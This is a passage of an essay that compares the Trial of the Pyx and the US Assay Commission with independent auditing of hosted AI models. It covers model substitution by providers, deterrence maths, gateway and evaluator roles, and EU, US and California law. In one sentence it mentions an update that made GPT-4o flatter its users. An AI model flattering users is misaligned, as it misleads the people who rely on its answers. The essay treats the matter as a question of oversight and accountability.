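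The Mint now tests its coins continually, but an outside trial can still be useful because the people who carry it out do not work for the Mint. This was also true in Newton's day, when the trial was already a second test. The Mint's own assayer had first tried another coin from the same batch, and if that coin was bad, the master had to recoin the metal at his own expense. Newton wrote that the two trials differed only in who carried them out and where.

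The United States had a similar institution, the Assay Commission, which the Newman Numismatic Portal describes as testing each year whether the mintmaster had issued debased coins. The Coinage Act of 1792 created the test and required officials including the Chief Justice and the Secretary of the Treasury to attend. If the metal was worse than the standard by more than one part in 144, or about 0.7 percent, the Act disqualified the mint officers concerned from their posts. Any officer who debased coins for profit faced the death penalty.

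Congress took the silver out of dimes and quarters in 1965, and out of half dollars a few years later. Presidents had long appointed members of the public to the commission, but Jimmy Carter named none from 1977 on, and in 1980 he signed the law that abolished it. By then, a coin's metal no longer determined what it could buy, so hardly anyone stood to lose from a bad result.

Since 1986, the US Mint has sold gold bullion coins to buyers who pay for the metal. It has done so without a new commission to test them, perhaps because any dealer can assay a coin and expose a bad one. Customers of a closed AI model can't run an equivalent test themselves, so an outside trial is more useful for models than for modern coins. The trial would still become a ceremony if the provider knew the probes in advance or if a failure had no consequences.

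### Who could test hosted models

No law appoints a jury for hosted models. Several groups could do part of the work, and the table lists their possible contributions, which are inferred.

| Tester | Advantage | What it can do after a failure | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | They have real replies from ordinary use | Leave, complain or sue | They may want a refund |
| Gateways | They can compare many providers of one model | Stop sending requests to a provider | They earn money from the providers' sales |
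| Developers of open weights | They have the exact weights and know the right settings | Publish results and warn customers | They often sell access themselves |
| Outside evaluators | They can specialize in testing | Publish a finding | They may depend on the company for access or money |

Customers who doubt which model they are being served have no equivalent of the public tester who checked doubtful coins in the Athenian marketplace. A large customer could test its own supplier, while a small one would probably rely on other people's results.

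A gateway such as OpenRouter has the power that a modern Pyx jury lacks, because it can cut a provider off. To see why that matters, take the invented provider from earlier, which earns $1.00 per million tokens honestly and an extra $0.30 by sending a fifth of its requests to a cheap substitute. On a trillion tokens a year, cheating brings in an extra G = $300,000. If an audit detects the substitution with probability p and the penalty is F, cheating stops paying on average when

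p × F > G

The random-string test detected substitution at this rate in 67 percent of audits. With one such audit a year, F would have to exceed about $448,000 to deter substitution. Repaying the $300,000 if caught would not be enough, since the provider would repay only $201,000 on average and keep the rest. Losing the gateway's business for a year if caught would cost the provider $1 million in honest profit. The average loss would then be $670,000, which is enough to deter it.

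Such a severe penalty also makes false alarms more harmful, and weekly audits with this test would produce about one a year for an honest provider. If the gateway acted only when the provider also failed a second, independent test with the same false-alarm rate, it would wrongly cut off an honest provider about once in 67 years. But if both tests rely on the same faulty reference, both will be wrong. Gateways also need to be checked, since several of the ten in Lin and colleagues' study appeared to return replies from models other than the one requested.

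Some developers already test the companies that host their models. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, released K2 Vendor Verifier in 2025. The tool sends the same requests to Moonshot's own endpoint and to other hosts, and compares how often the model calls an external tool, such as a search function, and whether the calls have a valid format. It tests how well a host serves Kimi and can expose faulty software or a poor quantized copy, but a good score does not establish that the weights are Moonshot's. Moonshot also has interests of its own, as Newton suspected the goldsmiths did, because it competes with the hosts it grades. Because the weights and the tool are public, a host that disputes a result can ask someone else to repeat the test.

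### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Outside evaluators have recently gained much more access to closed models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

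The announced terms cover access, scope and publication, but they do not establish a regular check that the weights used to serve customers are the ones the evaluators examined. Someone with an employee's access might be able to check this, but would have to make it part of the job and repeat it after every update.

Brundage and colleagues come closer to proposing such a check. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks" because companies keep changing their systems. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Between full audits, automated monitoring would check for changes in an endpoint's behavior and configuration. For a hosted model, one condition could be that the hash of the weights stays the same as when they were evaluated. If the hash changed, the finding would lapse until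 someone tested the new version.

Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An audit at the lowest level could therefore fail to catch a company that deliberately showed its auditors one model and served another.

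An evaluator who finds a substitution may be unable to do much about it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) compare Anthropic's plan with bank supervision, which Anthropic had named as its model. They argue that bank supervisors are effective because the bank doesn't control their pay, they can escalate from asking questions to giving orders, and they can ultimately stop the bank from doing something. In their view, the plan leaves out all three. They propose a pooled fund to pay evaluators and a contract that lets evaluators halt certain actions, such as the release of a model above a stated capability level.

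### How the Pyx has entered the AI debate

*Who Can Say No?* is also one of the few works on AI that mention the Trial of the Pyx. It lists the trial as number 49 of 50 older institutions, which include the football referee, quarantine and the devil's advocate. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the trial to illustrate independence, noting that centuries after the first trials "the maker of money is still not trusted to check its own money".

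The Trial of the Pyx is also cited as a precedent for a proposed body that would ask AI companies who has the authority to stop a dangerous system, and publish whether their answers were adequate. Its power, like that of the Pyx jury, would be "not to stop, but to make going ahead without an answer visible". That description fits the modern trial, which ends with a published verdict, but not the trial of 1318, after which a man went to prison.

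Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a body that would judge statements about who is in control. They specify that it "does not inspect weights", and they do not suggest testing whether an endpoint serves the advertised model. They stress that their 50 examples are illustrations, not evidence that an institution from one field will work in another. At the verdict in May, the head of the Goldsmiths' Company linked the trial to AI more loosely, telling the audience that in a world of AI and deepfakes it still tests "whether what is said to be gold, is gold".

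### What the law requires

A false model name falls first under ordinary consumer law. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Selling a small open model as GPT-5 would clearly qualify. Secretly serving an 8-bit copy of the advertised model is a harder case, because the commission would have to show that customers expected something else and that the difference was likely to affect their choices.

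A provider could violate Section 5 by mistake, because the commission does not have to prove intent. But a first violation usually leads to an order to stop, and fines come mainly if the company disobeys it. A provider that expects no worse than an order has little to lose by cheating, like the mint master who owed only his shortfall.

Newer AI laws deal mostly with the duties of developers. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation up to date and to show it on request to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. The provider must also give a more limited set of information to companies that build the model into their own products. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 53 does not require the provider to tell every customer when the model behind a name changes.

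The documentation duty in Article 53 of the EU's AI Act may not apply to hosts. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as training the original did. Quantizing a model, or training away its refusals, takes far less. A host that served such a copy would probably not have this duty, though it could still break consumer law by advertising the copy as the original.

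California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the developer of a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A wholly new model served under an old name would need a report if it was large enough. It is much less clear whether an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would need one, because the law does not define "substantially modified".

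None of these rules sets a remedy for hosted models or requires anyone to sample their replies. A false claim can be punished under the rules, but only after regulators, customers or researchers have proved it.

### A verdict with nobody to bind

Even proven cheating can be punished only if the person responsible can be identified. The mint master had signed a contract with the king, who knew where to find him. But unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found, and only one service had a valid company registration. An anonymous operator could ignore a verdict, shut down and start again under another name.

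Regulators might have more success with the companies that resellers depend on. A developer can suspend the account a reseller uses to access its models, and OpenAI warns that it may do so when someone resells access from an unsupported country. Suspension would hurt a reseller who passes on the genuine model against the rules, but not one who sells a small open model under OpenAI's name, because that reseller doesn't need an OpenAI account.
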